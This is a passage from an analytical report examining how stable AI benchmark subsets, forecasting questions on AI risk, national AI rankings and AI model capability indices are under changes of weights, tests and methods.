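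Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a greedy search to find five benchmarks that predict the rest with a median error of 3.93 points. The five cover graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), very hard questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam), competitive programming (Codeforces), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). A cheaper set of five had a median error of 4.55 points. These figures slightly understate the error, because they chose the sets using the same data on which they measured the error, and counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 30 scores, the median of all 30 errors is therefore only about the 40th percentile of the errors on the 25 real predictions.

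The predictions order models more accurately when their scores are far apart. They put 83.8 per cent of all pairs in the right order, and 92.1 per cent of pairs at least five points apart. These figures are medians across benchmarks, but if treated as simple shares, they imply that only about 56 per cent of the closer pairs were ordered correctly, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried to predict the scores of 27 models, released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 that November, using only older models. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score per new model, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These medians again count each known score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 30 scores, ten of them known, the median is therefore only about the 25th percentile of the errors on the other 20. This makes the improvement from one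 known score to five more convincing than the improvement from five to ten. The test did not include the 2026 models in the data, such as GPT-5.5. In a separate test, predictions for the newest third of the models were worse when based on the oldest third than on the middle third.

This result is more encouraging than Zhang and colleagues' but doesn't contradict it. Both studies found that predictions work best for models that resemble earlier ones. A typical 2025 release resembled its predecessors closely enough that its predicted score was off by about five points. Predictions would be less accurate for a model with an unusual mix of strengths, which is also the kind of model people would most want to test in full.

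Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that their five benchmarks suit their data from May 2026 and are not a permanent list. They also write that a benchmark with a predictable score may still be needed, because running it can reveal where a model fails or whether it has seen the answers. None of the five measures safety. Most of the 133 benchmarks test ability, so a small set that reproduces their scores well will also mostly test ability.

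Random selection offers some protection against gaming. If 50 random questions plus a regression do nearly as well as 50 chosen ones, whoever runs the benchmark can draw a new set each time, and developers can't know which questions to prepare for. Whole benchmarks are harder to rotate because they differ more from one another than the questions within one benchmark do. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, chosen sets of benchmarks did clearly better than random ones.

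### Choosing questions by how much they would change a forecast

A builder who cares about a particular outcome can choose indicators by how informative they are about it, and doesn't need a full index to reproduce. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with questions about the risk from AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for plausible earlier events that would change that probability a lot. The interviews produced 75 questions with definite answers.

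Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 2 per cent and thinks a warning sign has a 10 per cent chance of appearing. If it appeared, the forecast would rise to 11 per cent, and otherwise it would fall to 1 per cent. Measured simply in percentage points, the expected change is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8. Another event might raise the forecast to 50 per cent but have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The expected change is then about 0.1 points, so the question is much less useful.

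McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every platform question. Among questions with an answer due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the platforms' (p = .025). For those due between 2050 and 2070 the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their best question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, reached 6.34 per cent of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28 per cent for the best platform question.

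The ninefold figure depends on only eight raters, all relatively sceptical about the risk. In the small samples available, the worried experts valued questions about AI capabilities and alignment more highly, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, so a different panel might have kept different questions. The comparison questions were also easy to beat, because people visit forecasting platforms for questions that interest them in their own right, not for clues about extinction. The method was also resource-intensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions.

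Ranking questions by individual value doesn't remove overlap. Two warning signs may each be informative, but if they usually appear together, the second adds little once the first has an answer. To build a short list, one would have to pick the most valuable question, recalculate the value of the others given its answer, and repeat. That requires many more conditional forecasts, which people find hard to make even one at a time. The scores also measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and no one can check whether they do until the questions start to resolve in 2030.

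## Whether national AI rankings are stable

Several organisations rank countries on AI, and researchers have tested some of these rankings in the ways described above. The rankings variously measure how much AI research and business a country has, how responsibly it governs AI, or how well it is prepared for the possibility of sentient machines. In each ranking, a few countries keep their places under almost any reasonable weights, but the places of most countries in the middle of the table depend on which weights are chosen.

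### The Global AI Index

Campello and colleagues ran an early test on the 2023 Global AI Index, published by the British news company Tortoise Media. The index ranks 62 countries by a weighted sum of seven dimensions. Tortoise set the weights partly by importance and partly by how complete the data were.

The last column below shows effective importance, calculated with the straight-line formula from the correlations that Campello and colleagues published. The calculation assumes that all seven dimensions vary equally widely, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

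| Dimension | Stated weight | Share of the index's variance it would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.26 | 92% |
| Commercial ventures | 0.24 | 83% |
| Talent | 0.15 | 65% |
| Development | 0.14 | 81% |
| Infrastructure | 0.11 | 49% |
| Operating environment | 0.06 | 21% |
| Government strategy | 0.04 | 22% |

Development has little more than half the weight of commercial ventures but would explain almost as much of the variation in the index, because it correlates at 0.85 with research and 0.83 with commercial ventures. Every pair of components correlates positively, from 0.23 for commercial ventures and government strategy to 0.86 for research and commercial ventures. Wilks's theorem therefore suggests that this index should be fairly insensitive to its weights.

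Campello and colleagues drew random weights, first without restriction and then keeping Tortoise's order of importance. They combined the results of each set of draws into a single ranking using Condorcet's pairwise method.

| Place | Published | Random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | United States | United States |
| 2 | China | China | China |
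| 3 | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore |
| 4 | United Kingdom | South Korea | United Kingdom |
| 5 | Canada | Germany | Israel |
| 6 | South Korea | Canada | Switzerland |
| 7 | Israel | United Kingdom | Canada |
| 8 | Germany | Finland | Germany |
| 9 | Switzerland | Japan | South Korea |
| 10 | Finland | Netherlands | Netherlands |

The United States and China came first and second in every version, including those that adjusted for overlap between the dimensions. Singapore came third in all but one. The United Kingdom's fourth place depends on using roughly Tortoise's weights, since it fell to seventh when any weights were allowed.

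Below fourth place, very small changes in the weights can change the ranking. Moving 0.01 of weight from operating environment to infrastructure makes Canada and South Korea swap places. This is the smallest possible change, because Tortoise gives its weights to two decimals. No panel could defend a choice between 0.11 and 0.12, so it is reasonable to treat the two countries as tied.

### What the distance of 0.30 measures

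Across all 62 countries, the published ranking has a Kendall distance of about 0.30 from the random-weight ranking. Campello and colleagues take this as proof that different weights can produce distinct rankings. Different weights can do that, but they are unlikely to account for most of a distance this large.

One reason for doubt is that Tortoise's weights are not unusual. Their standard deviation is 0.54 times their mean, compared with about 0.58 for a typical set of the random weights. Tortoise's ranking should therefore be about as far from the central ranking as a typical random draw, which was only about 0.1 away. The correlations between the dimensions also suggest a small distance. If all the dimensions are normally distributed and vary equally, replacing Tortoise's weights with equal ones should give a distance of about 0.08. The distance would be about 0.11 if operating environment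 and government strategy varied twice as widely as the rest. Even if all seven dimensions were uncorrelated and varied equally, it would be only 0.16.

The random weights that keep Tortoise's order of importance allow a more precise check. If the researchers drew seven numbers between 0 and 1, sorted them and divided each by their sum, the average weights would be about 0.25, 0.21, 0.18, 0.14, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.04, from most to least important. Tortoise's weights, in the same order, are 0.26, 0.24, 0.15, 0.14, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. Rankings based on such similar weights should disagree on 1 or 2 per cent of country pairs, but the reported distance between the published ranking and the ordered-weight ranking is 0.26.

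A distance of 0.21 also appears when the weights do not change at all. In this version, Campello and colleagues kept Tortoise's weights and replaced the weighted sum with a Choquet integral, a formula that lets the builder discount dimensions that overlap. When every interaction is negative, as here, their formula simplifies to

$$s=\sum_j w_j g_j+\frac12\sum_{j<k}|I_{jk}|\,|g_j-g_k|$$

where $g_j$ is a country's score on dimension $j$ and $I_{jk}$ is the interaction between dimensions $j$ and $k$. The second sum is a bonus for uneven scores, because a country that does well on one of two overlapping dimensions gets extra credit for the better one.

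Each of the 21 interactions is at most 0.029 in size, but together they add up to 0.36. A country whose dimension scores are 10 points further apart than another country's gets about 1.8 more points from the bonus. That can reorder countries with nearly equal scores, but it does not look like enough to reorder a fifth of all pairs. If scores were normally distributed and the bonus were unrelated to the original index, reordering that many pairs would require the bonus to vary about four fifths as much as the index.

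The top ten also hardly changed. It kept the same ten countries, with two swaps between adjacent ranks, so 2 of its 45 pairs of countries changed order. The other 400 or so reversals must all be among the remaining 52 countries, where they make up 30 per cent of the pairs.

Something else must be contributing. Tortoise's published ranking may not follow exactly from the seven dimension scores and the rounded weights, or the calculation may have mismatched the two lists of countries. The distance between the published ranking and a plain weighted sum with Tortoise's weights would settle this, but Campello and colleagues do not report it. Until someone does, the 0.30 is not a measure of the weights' effect on this index. The distance of 0.1 between a typical draw and the central ranking is a better estimate, and it corresponds to about 190 of the 1,891 pairs of countries.

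Campello and colleagues also recommend their own rankings as more robust than Tortoise's because theirs are closer to the rankings from the draws. But they built their rankings from those draws, so this closeness is expected and doesn't show that their rankings describe countries' AI capacity any better.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

A more thorough test accompanies the second edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which scores 135 countries on how they govern AI. The index has three pillars: government policy on AI (weighted 0.6), civil society involvement (0.1), and enabling conditions such as the rule of law and data protection (0.3). The weights come from a budget allocation by the first edition's core team, who considered data quality as well as importance.

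The audit, which used an adapted version of the Joint Research Centre's software, produced 47 sets of rankings. Of these, 42 came from combining seven methods of normalisation, three sets of weights (published, equal and random) and two kinds of mean. The other five used ranks or pairwise comparisons. Under linear models, 65.2 per cent of countries shifted by ten places or fewer, and 32.6 per cent by five or fewer. (The printed intervals match these figures closely if "shift" means the full width of a country's interval.)

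| Country | Published rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6 to 11 |
| United States | 27 | 21 to 33 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135 to 135 |

The intervals average 5.6 places in the top ten, 12.5 places between 41st and 90th, and 4 places among the last twenty. China has the widest interval, and its published rank is near the top of it, so most of the alternatives lower China's rank. South Africa's published rank is near the bottom of its interval.

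A simple example shows how the weights could change the order of two countries. Suppose one country scores 70 on policy, 5 on civil society and 40 on enabling conditions, and another scores 45, 40 and 55. The first leads by 54.5 to 47.5 under the published weights but trails by 38.3 to 46.7 under equal weights. The 60 per cent weight on policy benefits any country that scores much higher on policy than on civil society.

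Adeleke and colleagues attribute the low weight on civil society partly to patchy data, and want to increase it as the data improve. The next edition could then rank countries differently even if none of them has changed and nobody has revised their view of how much civil society matters.

The printed intervals make the ranking look more stable than the full audit does. They use only the 15 of the 47 sets that have linear normalisation and an arithmetic mean, and they leave out each country's highest and lowest rank, so 13 results per country remain. They therefore exclude geometric averaging, which Adeleke and colleagues found to be the most disruptive choice, especially when combined with equal weights.

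Because many countries score zero on some indicators, they had already softened the geometric mean's penalty for low scores by adding 50 to every pillar score before taking the mean and subtracting 50 afterwards. A country with 80, 0 and 60 on the three pillars has a weighted arithmetic mean of 66. An ordinary geometric mean would give it zero, but the adjusted version gives it 62.4.

Leaving out the methods that use only ranks is easy to defend, since most of them ignore the index's structure or the size of the gaps between countries. Geometric averaging keeps the pillars and their weights, and changes only how far strong policy can make up for a weak civil society. Adeleke and colleagues evidently don't think that good results should fully offset every failing, since they deduct up to 10 per cent from the final score of any country whose government has deployed AI systems that pose unacceptable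 risks. The deduction affects 35 countries, and the audit did not vary its size.

In the responsible AI ranking, about 59 per cent of countries have intervals less than ten places wide, compared with 61 per cent of the 139 economies in the Global Innovation Index. But the Global Innovation Index audit's intervals cover changes in the type of mean, and the responsible AI ranking's do not, so the responsible AI ranking is probably less stable.

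The rankings changed little when any single indicator was removed. Removing the share of electricity from low-carbon sources had the largest effect, moving countries by 34 places in total, or an average of a quarter of a place each. Removing cultural and linguistic diversity moved them by 30 places in total, and removing access to redress and remedy by 24. Low-carbon electricity has a correlation of only 0.14 with the rule of law, which helps explain why the other indicators can't replace it.

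The five civil society indicators affected the ranking less when removed one at a time, but each has only 2 per cent of the total weight, compared with 6.7 per cent if the pillars were weighted equally. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether civil society is redundant. It also does not show what would happen if several indicators were removed at once, as they would be in a short version of the index.

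### Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) ranks 36 countries by AI activity. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the ranking with 42 indicators in eight pillars. Four senior members of the tool's team each chose weights individually, and the default weight for each pillar and indicator is the median of their four choices. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so one person's different opinion can change it.

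| Pillar | Weight on the tool's 0–10 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 28.6% |
| Economy | 8 | 22.9% |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.1% |
| Policy and governance | 4 | 11.4% |
| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.7% |
| Education | 2 | 5.7% |
| Public opinion | 2 | 5.7% |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.9% |

The responsible AI pillar counts submissions on the subject to six academic conferences. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that this measures how much a country's researchers write about responsible AI, not how its companies behave. They say the team considered the pillar relatively important but lowered its weight because some countries were better represented in the data. Yet their coverage table shows figures for all 36 countries for all six conferences. In an appendix, they instead cite possible overlap with research and development. Under either explanation, the pillar's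 5.7 per cent weight does not represent the panel's view of how much responsible AI matters.

The tool measures compute by the number of supercomputers in a country and their combined capacity, both taken from the Top500 list. Together, these two indicators have a stated share of 8.8 per cent. In 2023, however, no country had data for another infrastructure indicator, exports of semiconductor parts. When this happens, the tool redistributes the indicator's weight to the others. By the published formula, this raised the share of the two compute indicators to 12.1 per cent that year, although no one had decided that compute should count for more.

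A quarter of the countries had no figure for either compute indicator, and the tool filled these gaps with the median. If some of these countries have no figure because they have no listed supercomputer, the median overstates their computing capacity. Fattorini and colleagues also note that data on data centres are missing, and data centres matter more for commercial AI than national supercomputers do.

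The published scores for 2023 are enough to calculate the minimum weight that would have to move before some countries could change places. The United States scored 70.06, China 40.17, the United Kingdom 27.21 and India 25.54. In the earlier robustness formula, $a/(a+b)$, $a$ is the published margin and $b$ is the trailing country's largest possible lead. Every indicator runs from 0 to 100, so $b$ cannot exceed 100 and the minimum is $a/(a+100)$.

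| Comparison, 2023 | Margin in points | Share of total weight that can move in any way without a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| United States over China | 29.89 | at least 23% |
| China over the United Kingdom | 12.96 | at least 11% |
| United Kingdom over India | 1.67 | at least 1.6% |
| United Arab Emirates over France | 0.18 | at least 0.2% |

The true figures are probably higher, since they equal these minimums only if the trailing country has the best score and the leader the worst on the same indicator. The United States' lead over China would survive any modest disagreement about weights, but no one can be sure that the United Arab Emirates, in fifth place, belongs ahead of France, in sixth. Fattorini and colleagues themselves warn that countries outside the top few are so close together that slight adjustments to the weights can change their ranks significantly.

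They also publish three partial indices, which work like three very different sets of weights. The United States ranks first in all of them, so it would lead under any weighted average of the three. China ranks second on innovation and on economic competitiveness, but the United Kingdom and Belgium rank second and third on policy and public engagement.

When the tool divides by population, the United States falls from first to third with 27.29, behind Luxembourg with 46.84 and Singapore with 43.72. Choosing between totals and per-person amounts is part of defining what the index measures, and a test that varies only the weights does not show the effect of that choice.

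### From 42 indicators to 23

The 2025 edition of the Global AI Vibrancy Tool is a natural test of whether fewer indicators would give the same ranking, but the published results aren't enough to answer this. According to AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, Stanford cut the scoring indicators from 42 to 23, grouped in seven pillars, and merged education, workforce and diversity into a new Talent pillar. Stanford's summary of the release, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), mentions "a streamlined indicator set" without giving a number.

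The figure of 23 indicators is plausible, but it comes from a secondary source, and other descriptions conflict with it. AIgazine's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score as 36 countries compete* gives 42 indicators in eight categories but lists only seven categories, including talent, so its figures may come from the older version. The web page for Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* also describes 42 indicators, with rankings up to 2023. Three of the 42 indicators already had a weight of zero, so the cut was smaller than it sounds.

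| | 2023 data, older version | 2024 data, newer version |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 70.06 (1st) | 78.60 (1st) |
| China | 40.17 (2nd) | 36.95 (2nd) |
| India | 25.54 (4th) | 21.59 (3rd) |

The newer scores come from AIgazine, and Al Majalla's *The global AI race heats up* gives the same order. The top two countries kept their places. India overtook the United Kingdom even though India's score fell by about four points, so the United Kingdom's must have fallen by more.

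Between the columns, the data became a year newer, the list of indicators became shorter, and the weights changed along with the pillars. Any of these changes could have put India ahead. In 2023 the United Kingdom had the most AI study programmes, and education was a separate pillar with 5.7 per cent of the weight. A 30-point lead on that pillar would have accounted for all of the United Kingdom's 1.67-point overall lead over India. Folding education into a larger pillar could have removed that advantage even if neither country's universities had changed.

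Two extra calculations would separate the causes. Scoring the 2024 data with the old indicators and weights would show the effect of the new data. Scoring the same data with the short list, while giving each dropped indicator's weight to its closest substitutes, would show the effect of the cut. Any remaining difference between this second ranking and the new one would come from the new weights.

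Readers can do part of this themselves. The older tool lets users change every weight, so someone with the list of 23 could set the dropped indicators' weights to zero and see how that affects the 2023 ranking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the tool will be updated by the end of the year, which will give Stanford another chance to publish such a comparison.

### The Sentience Readiness Index

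A ranking that is stable under new weights can still be uncertain for another reason. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scores 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Language models scored the jurisdictions on six categories, and human reviewers revised the scores. Policy and professional readiness each have a weight of 20 per cent, and research, institutions, public discourse and adaptive capacity each have 15 per cent.

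Rost varied the two largest weights by five percentage points, and the rank correlation with the published ranking stayed above 0.99. With equal weights it was 0.995. Both tests change the weights only slightly. The published weights are already nearly equal, so making them exactly equal changes them about as much as the ±25 per cent noise discussed earlier. A larger change, with 30 per cent each on research and adaptive capacity and 10 per cent on everything else, still gave a correlation of 0.957, although ten jurisdictions moved to a different readiness tier. In all the tests, the United Kingdom and the European Union stayed in the first two places, and Russia and Turkey in the last two.

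Switching to a geometric mean reversed the order of about 5 per cent of country pairs. Italy moved the most, falling from 24th to 29th, because it scored only 5 on professional readiness.

Scores in the different categories are so strongly correlated that one statistical dimension accounts for 70.7 per cent of their variance. Rost interprets this as a general readiness factor. The correlation could also come partly from the scoring, if a model's general bias in favour of a country raises that country's scores in every category.

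Repeated scoring changed the results much more than new weights did. For the 15 jurisdictions that were scored in at least three rounds, the typical standard deviation between rounds was 4.39 points, while neighbours in the ranking are 1.16 points apart on average. The Netherlands' scores ranged from 30.4 to 50.3. The United Kingdom leads the United States by 3.75 points, but if the errors are independent and normally distributed, one new round for each would put the United States ahead about 27 per cent of the time.

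The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Applying the weights to the category scores gives the United States 43.5 instead of the published 45.25, and Japan 43.95, which would put Japan third. Rost attributes such differences to rounding, but rounding six scores to whole numbers can change their weighted average by at most half a point.

Rost advises readers to rely on the tiers and to treat the order within them as indicative. This is sound advice, but some jurisdictions score close to a tier boundary. The highest tier that any jurisdiction reached starts at 40. France scored 40.45 and Austria 39.25.

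### Which places hold

The United States and China hold the most secure positions in the two rankings of AI capacity. They stayed first and second under random weights in the Global AI Index, and their margins in Stanford's ranking are large enough to allow for considerable disagreement about the weights. Neither result can be extended to an index that measures something other than AI capacity.

| Country | Global AI Index, 2023 | Stanford, 2023 | Responsible AI, 2026 | Sentience readiness, 2026 |
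|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 27 | 3 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 42 | 21 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Singapore | 3 | 10 | 40 | not ranked |
| Germany | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| South Korea | 6 | 7 | 37 | 14 |

China's rank differs by 40 places between the capacity rankings and the responsible AI ranking, more than any change of weights moved it within a single index. This comparison is rough because the indices cover different numbers of countries. Even so, anyone assessing China's performance has to decide what to measure before debating weights.

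In the capacity rankings, a difference of one or two places between about fifth and tenth means almost nothing. In the middle of the responsible AI ranking, even a difference of ten places may not mean much. Norway stays first and South Sudan last in every linear version that Adeleke and colleagues report.

These findings don't automatically apply to the Oxford Insights index of government readiness, the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index or the OECD.AI Index, which have their own indicators, countries and weights. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares how AI indices choose, group and weight their indicators, but it deliberately leaves out their scores and rankings, so it can't show whether the rankings are stable. To judge a country's rank in one of these indices, a reader needs the scores of the countries ranked near it and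 a recalculation under other weights.

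## Whether indices of AI models and developers are stable

Several publishers of AI indices release enough detail for readers to do that recalculation themselves. Three of these indices score models. One takes its weights from its authors' judgement, one from the choice of tests, and one from a statistical fit. A fourth index grades companies on safety.

### Ten abilities with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and quality of its thinking. Its "AGI score" covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on a century of human test results. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues weight each ability at 10 per cent to give priority to breadth.

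OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. It got 10 out of 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning, 6 for hearing, 4 each for vision, working memory and memory retrieval, 3 for speed and 0 for storing new long-term memories. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent, with 0 for reasoning, vision, hearing and storing new long-term memories.

| How the ten scores are combined | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
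|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, as published | 27 | 57 |
| Each weight between 5 and 15%, least favourable to the model | 15.5 | 43.5 |
| Each weight between 5 and 15%, most favourable to the model | 38.5 | 70.5 |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged into one ability | 27.8 | 61.1 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric mean, with each zero replaced by 1% | 9.3 | 38.6 |
| Geometric mean, with each zero replaced by 5% | 17.6 | 45.3 |

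GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The scores are much less stable than this ranking. Even if the weights vary only between 5 and 15 per cent, GPT-5's score can be anywhere from 43.5 to 70.5.

The list of abilities matters as much as the weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory as Hendrycks and colleagues but keeps only five domains, four for kinds of reasoning (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal) and one for the senses and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores for the abilities that best match the four reasoning domains average 77.5 for GPT-5 and 25 for GPT-4. The match is rough, but most of GPT-5's gain over its score on the full list comes from leaving out memory and speed, where it did badly.

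With an arithmetic mean, a zero on one ability lowers a model's score by exactly 10 points, so a system that could form no new memories but was perfect at everything else would score 90. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this kind of compensation. The geometric mean has the opposite fault, because a single zero makes the whole index zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get zero, so the index shows no progress between them. Scoring 1 per cent instead of 0 on memory storage would raise GPT-5 from 0 to 38.6, yet few tests can reliably distinguish those two scores.

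Under the definition, only a score of 100 counts as AGI. With any positive weights and either kind of mean, a system scores 100 only if it reaches 100 on all ten abilities. The weights can therefore affect how close a system appears to be to AGI, but not whether it qualifies.

### A changing set of tests

Most scores for AI models don't start from a theory of abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to the literature on human testing, and usually rely on collections of benchmarks instead. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is one such collection. Version 5.0.1 of the index, in use since November 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its four categories (knowledge work, coding,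 science and general) each have 25 per cent of the weight, and individual tests have between 5 and 15 per cent.

Artificial Analysis used nine versions of its index in 2026. Of the ten tests in January's version 4.0, it has kept one nearly unchanged, replaced three with harder successors and dropped six. In version 5.0, two tests new to the index received 30 per cent of the weight. When it announced version 4.3, the company said such changes bring the index closer to real work, make it harder to game and replace tests that leading models have nearly mastered.

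Two of the changes can be checked, at least roughly, because scores for the same models exist from before and after.

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| *Version 3.0 to 4.0, January 2026* | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 73 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 |
| *Version 4.0 to 4.1, June 2026* | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 |
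| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 |

The version 3.0 scores come from AIgazine. Most of the version 4.0 scores in the June comparison come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a 7 June copy of the ranking. The version 4.0 score for Kimi K2.6 comes from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) published the version 4.1 scores itself. The copies may not always use the same model settings, so a difference of about a point means little.

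In January, Gemini 3 Pro went from joint first of the three to last, although none of the models had changed. In June, the top two models kept their order, and the gap between them barely changed. But the three models lower in the table, all with openly downloadable weights, lost between 7.5 and 11 points, while the top two lost about 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro overtook Kimi K2.6, and the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and MiniMax M3 grew from 6.7 points to 12. Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones would therefore have differed before and after the update.

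Counts of labs above a fixed threshold are even less stable when an index is revised. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *Four frontier launches in eight days* that six labs had a model scoring above 50 on its index, up from two in early June. Both counts use version 4.1. On version 4.0, which was still in use in early June, at least nine labs were above 50.

Changing the category weights has a smaller effect than changing the tests. In a guide to version 5.0, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, with a total of 26.0. The total would be 27.2 under the category weights of version 4.1 (34, 24, 24 and 18 per cent) and 28.1 under those of version 4.3 (30, 20, 20 and 30 per cent). These recalculated totals are approximate because some tests have since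 changed category, but a two-point difference is well below the falls of 5 to 11 points in June. A change of that size can still reorder the leaders, because the top three models in July were three points apart.

The conversion to a common scale also sets an effective weight. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work with a 15 per cent weight, produces Elo ratings, which rate models by head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis converts them with

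$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{Elo}-500}{2000}$$

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. A lead of 100 Elo points is therefore worth 5 points on the test and 0.75 on the index. If the company had divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth twice as much at the same stated weight. It reserves the right to change these parameters as models improve.

Some updates change the rankings little. Artificial Analysis (2026) found them "largely consistent" after an August update that mainly replaced the models that grade the answers. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* also describes separate indices for professions such as law and finance, which weight each capability by how often it comes up in that field's work. These indices don't make the general one more stable, but a bank that uses them to choose a model has less need of the general index.

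### Weights estimated from the scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has no panel and no stated weights for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. It belongs to item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams, and the usual formula is

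$$s_{mb}\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $s_{mb}$ is model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

Each benchmark still has an implied weight. If the fit minimises squared errors, an unexpected result affects a model's score in proportion to the slope of the benchmark's curve, $\alpha_b\,s(1-s)$. The slope is $0.25\alpha_b$ when a model scores 50 per cent and $0.0475\alpha_b$ when it scores 95 per cent, so for the same $\alpha_b$, an unexpected result counts about a fifth as much at the higher score. A benchmark that strong models have mastered therefore loses influence on their scores without anyone deciding to remove it, whereas Artificial Analysis has to issue a new version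 of its index to remove one.

Adding a benchmark can change a model's estimated capability, as an invented example shows. Suppose $\alpha_b$ is 1 for every test and a model has scored 73 per cent on a test of difficulty 0 and 50 per cent on a test of difficulty 1. Both results imply a capability of 1.0. Epoch then adds another test of difficulty 1, and the model scores 38 per cent, which on its own would imply a capability of about 0.5. With the difficulties held fixed, the estimate falls to 0.82. If the new test had been very easy (difficulty −3) and the model had scored 97 per cent, that result alone would also imply about 0.5, but the estimate would hardly move from 1.0. New benchmarks tend to be hard, so they change the scores of the leading models most.

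The published scale can also change. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. If GPT-5 is 2 units of capability above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a third model is 1 unit above GPT-5, the third model scores 160. If new data widen the estimated distance between the two anchors to 2.2 units, the third model's score drops to 159.1 even though its lead over GPT-5 is unchanged. Such shifts don't alter the ranking, but they do affect measurements of the pace of progress.

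The estimates also depend on how many tests of each kind Epoch includes, as the first principal component did in the earlier example. Epoch's benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing.

Epoch's estimates come with uncertainty intervals, and at least one index uses them as weights. Vyas, in *LLM Benchmark Results*, gives Epoch's index a weight of

$$30\%\times\left(1-\frac{\text{width of the model's 90\% interval}}{\text{range of scores across models}}\right)$$

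in a wider composite. This sounds prudent, but it means that two models in the same table have different weights, and a model can then lose to one that it beats on everything. Suppose model X scores 90 on Epoch's index, rescaled to 100, and 60 on everything else, with an interval half as wide as the range. Model Y scores 88 and 59, with an interval a tenth as wide. Epoch's index gets a weight of 15 per cent for X and 27 for Y. If the other components always have 70 and the builder rescales the weights to sum to 1, X gets 65.3 and Y gets 67.1.

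*Frontier Lag* tested whether the choice of index affects a research finding. It measured capability gaps in 18,574 academic papers with Epoch's index, then repeated the analysis with Artificial Analysis's index. The first two results kept their sign, which is some evidence that their direction doesn't depend on the choice between these indices. However, the second index covered only 55 per cent of the papers, and a result can keep its sign while changing a lot in size.

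### Grades for nine developers

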